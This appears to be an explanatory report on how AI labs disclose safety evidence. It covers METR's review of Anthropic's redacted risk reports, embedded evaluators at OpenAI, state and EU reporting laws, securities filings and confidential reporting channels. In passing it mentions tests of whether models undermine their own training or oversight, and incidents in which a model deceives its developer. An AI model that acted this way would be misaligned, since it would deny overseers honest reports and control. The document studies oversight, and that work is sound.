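Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival labs move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

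A lab can usually report a danger, such as a model giving a novice working instructions for a weapon, without revealing how it trained the model. Research acceleration is much harder to report this way because the evidence consists of training metrics, computing budgets and forecasts for future models, the information a rival would most like to see. METR could safely publish its conclusion, but not all the evidence for it.

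### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the acceleration was still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

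METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

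Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for this difference between the two versions. Knowing that the estimate was 1.97 rather than "less than 2" wouldn't help a rival train a better model, and the public version already revealed that Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic may have just summarised its findings badly. But the number mattered because it was so close to the threshold, and the public learned of it only because METR read both versions.

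Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may not be able to tell when evidence has been left out. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February risk report, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. They had looked at redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave them the full text.

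In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal in August that it did not have to, some of it alarming. That praise assumes Anthropic did not leave out the worst, and ordinary readers cannot check whether that is true.

### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of the companies' models.

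METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. Still, an evaluator that will need the lab's permission again next year has a reason to be lenient, and a lab less tolerant of criticism could choose a more lenient evaluator.

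OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

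| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from building Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to the agreed scope | Limited to the agreed scope |

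Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week project, in which Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its work. Apollo has already used this right to complain that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a firm finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December. If Apollo had lacked this right, OpenAI could have presented an inconclusive inspection as a reassuring one.

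### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with very large amounts of computing power. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

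| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What labs may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
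| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety rules and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These internal-use summaries are important because labs now keep some of their strongest models in-house. However, the public cannot request them from the state.

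The California law handles redactions more carefully than most evaluation agreements do. A lab that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. If the state's attorney general later sues, the court can compare the two versions. This should discourage labs from redacting material just because it is embarrassing, but nobody routinely checks the redactions beforehand.

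Under the EU code, labs send regulators a fuller report than the one they publish, and EU law requires the regulators to protect trade secrets. The regulators can therefore judge evidence of danger even when it is mixed with commercial detail. The public still has to trust the regulators, whose jobs don't depend on the lab's goodwill.

Incident reports have a narrower use. In California, incidents include deaths and injuries from a loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Faster research does not count as an incident, so METR's finding would not have triggered a report.

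California's fines are also very small. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A lab that expected disclosure to reduce its profits by $200 million would rather pay the California fine, unless it also feared the bad publicity.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so an override depends on Congress or the courts. Labs also try to influence which laws pass. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed an early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the weaker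 SB 53.

### What investors have a right to know

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business, its finances and the main risks of investing. Buyers can sue the company if the statement leaves out a required fact that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

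This gave Anthropic a strong reason to be precise about its safety threshold. Zinner compared three versions of one passage in the company's filing.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

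US courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possible risk when it has already happened. That may explain the change on 2 November, although Anthropic has not given its reasons.

The policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's research as a whole.

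Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law therefore led Anthropic to disclose an important safety finding in a document that most people never read. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Investors learned the conclusion without rivals learning much about the method, but nobody outside the company could check the forecast.

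Investors and the public also care about different things. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, so their expected loss is only $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value. The public might consider this risk important even though few investors would.

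Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, likewise complains that the filing presents AI's risks as possible harm to the company. About 30% of the filing deals with risks. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm to everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still understates the danger.

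Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

Securities law also works better for some labs than for others. A danger that would be material to Anthropic might be too small to matter to investors in Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. And once a company has sold its shares, it can often stay silent. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company has said misleading.

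### Reporting in confidence

A government can sometimes see safety information that isn't public. In *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written answer of 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before labs deploy them. But labs take part voluntarily, and a dispute in the same week showed how little a legislature can demand.

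A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted the case against publication but said it did not rule out a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

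Byrne's argument about rivals is sound, provided the committee keeps the information secret. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, because each new reader adds to the risk. But METR's staff have already seen much of this evidence, so the company evidently accepts some of that risk. Unlike with the committee, though, Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it.

The US Congress has more power over an American company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress use a subpoena to order Anthropic to hand over documents. Congress does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse.

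Employees can report a danger without waiting for the lab to disclose it. SB 53 protects staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It covers only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not protect them if they go to the press. A 2016 federal law also lets anyone give trade secrets to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, so an employee can hand over the full evidence without first removing the commercial parts. This law may not cover a report about a dangerous model, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

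Labs can also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A lab that receives a warning can fix the same flaw in its own model. However, this channel is also the most likely to make competitors speed up their own work, because the information goes directly to them.

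Antitrust law limits what labs can tell one another. Suppose two labs tell each other when they plan to release their next models, then agree to delay both releases by three months for more safety tests. Neither lab falls behind the other, but customers lose three months of competition. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

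Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk than sharing commercial plans. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said companies could exchange information about cyber threats with little legal risk, because it is very different from prices or business plans. Labs could follow the same approach by sending test results through a neutral body, leaving out release dates, and deciding separately how to respond.

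Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged instead to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. If the agreements do meet those commitments, a company can keep the pledge while limiting what its evaluators see.

### How to tell whether a redaction is justified

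The labs have a serious case for withholding some evidence. A description of how someone got around a model's safeguards can help the next attacker. Details of how a lab sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. That would hurt the lab commercially, and it would also be dangerous if faster progress leaves less time for safety work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the METR redactions on these grounds but admitted that they made the work harder to check. OpenAI's response to the rumour about the Millennium problems suggests that even a vague hint can affect what a rival does.

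A lab's stated reason for withholding information can apply to much of what it knows, and the same redactions protect its profits, so outsiders can't learn much from the reason alone. They can learn more by asking what a rival or attacker could do with the missing information. For example, a table of training metrics could save a rival months of experiments, while an admission that a safety estimate is uncertain would help it very little.

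Somebody has to see the original to apply this test. An evaluator can do so and report the result in general terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The statement reveals no secrets, and readers can compare it with what METR said about the November redactions. It would be more convincing if a second evaluator, chosen by a regulator, had read the same material.

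Redactions could also expire. If the knowledge a developer carries from one model to the next loses 39–50% of its value each year, as Zhang and colleagues estimated, only about 25–37% is left after two years. A lab that still withheld the evidence after that would need a better reason than competition. The end date for information that helps attackers could depend on when the lab fixes the problem. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Labs could treat ways around their safeguards similarly, but they might have to keep a flaw secret longer if nobody knew how to fix it.
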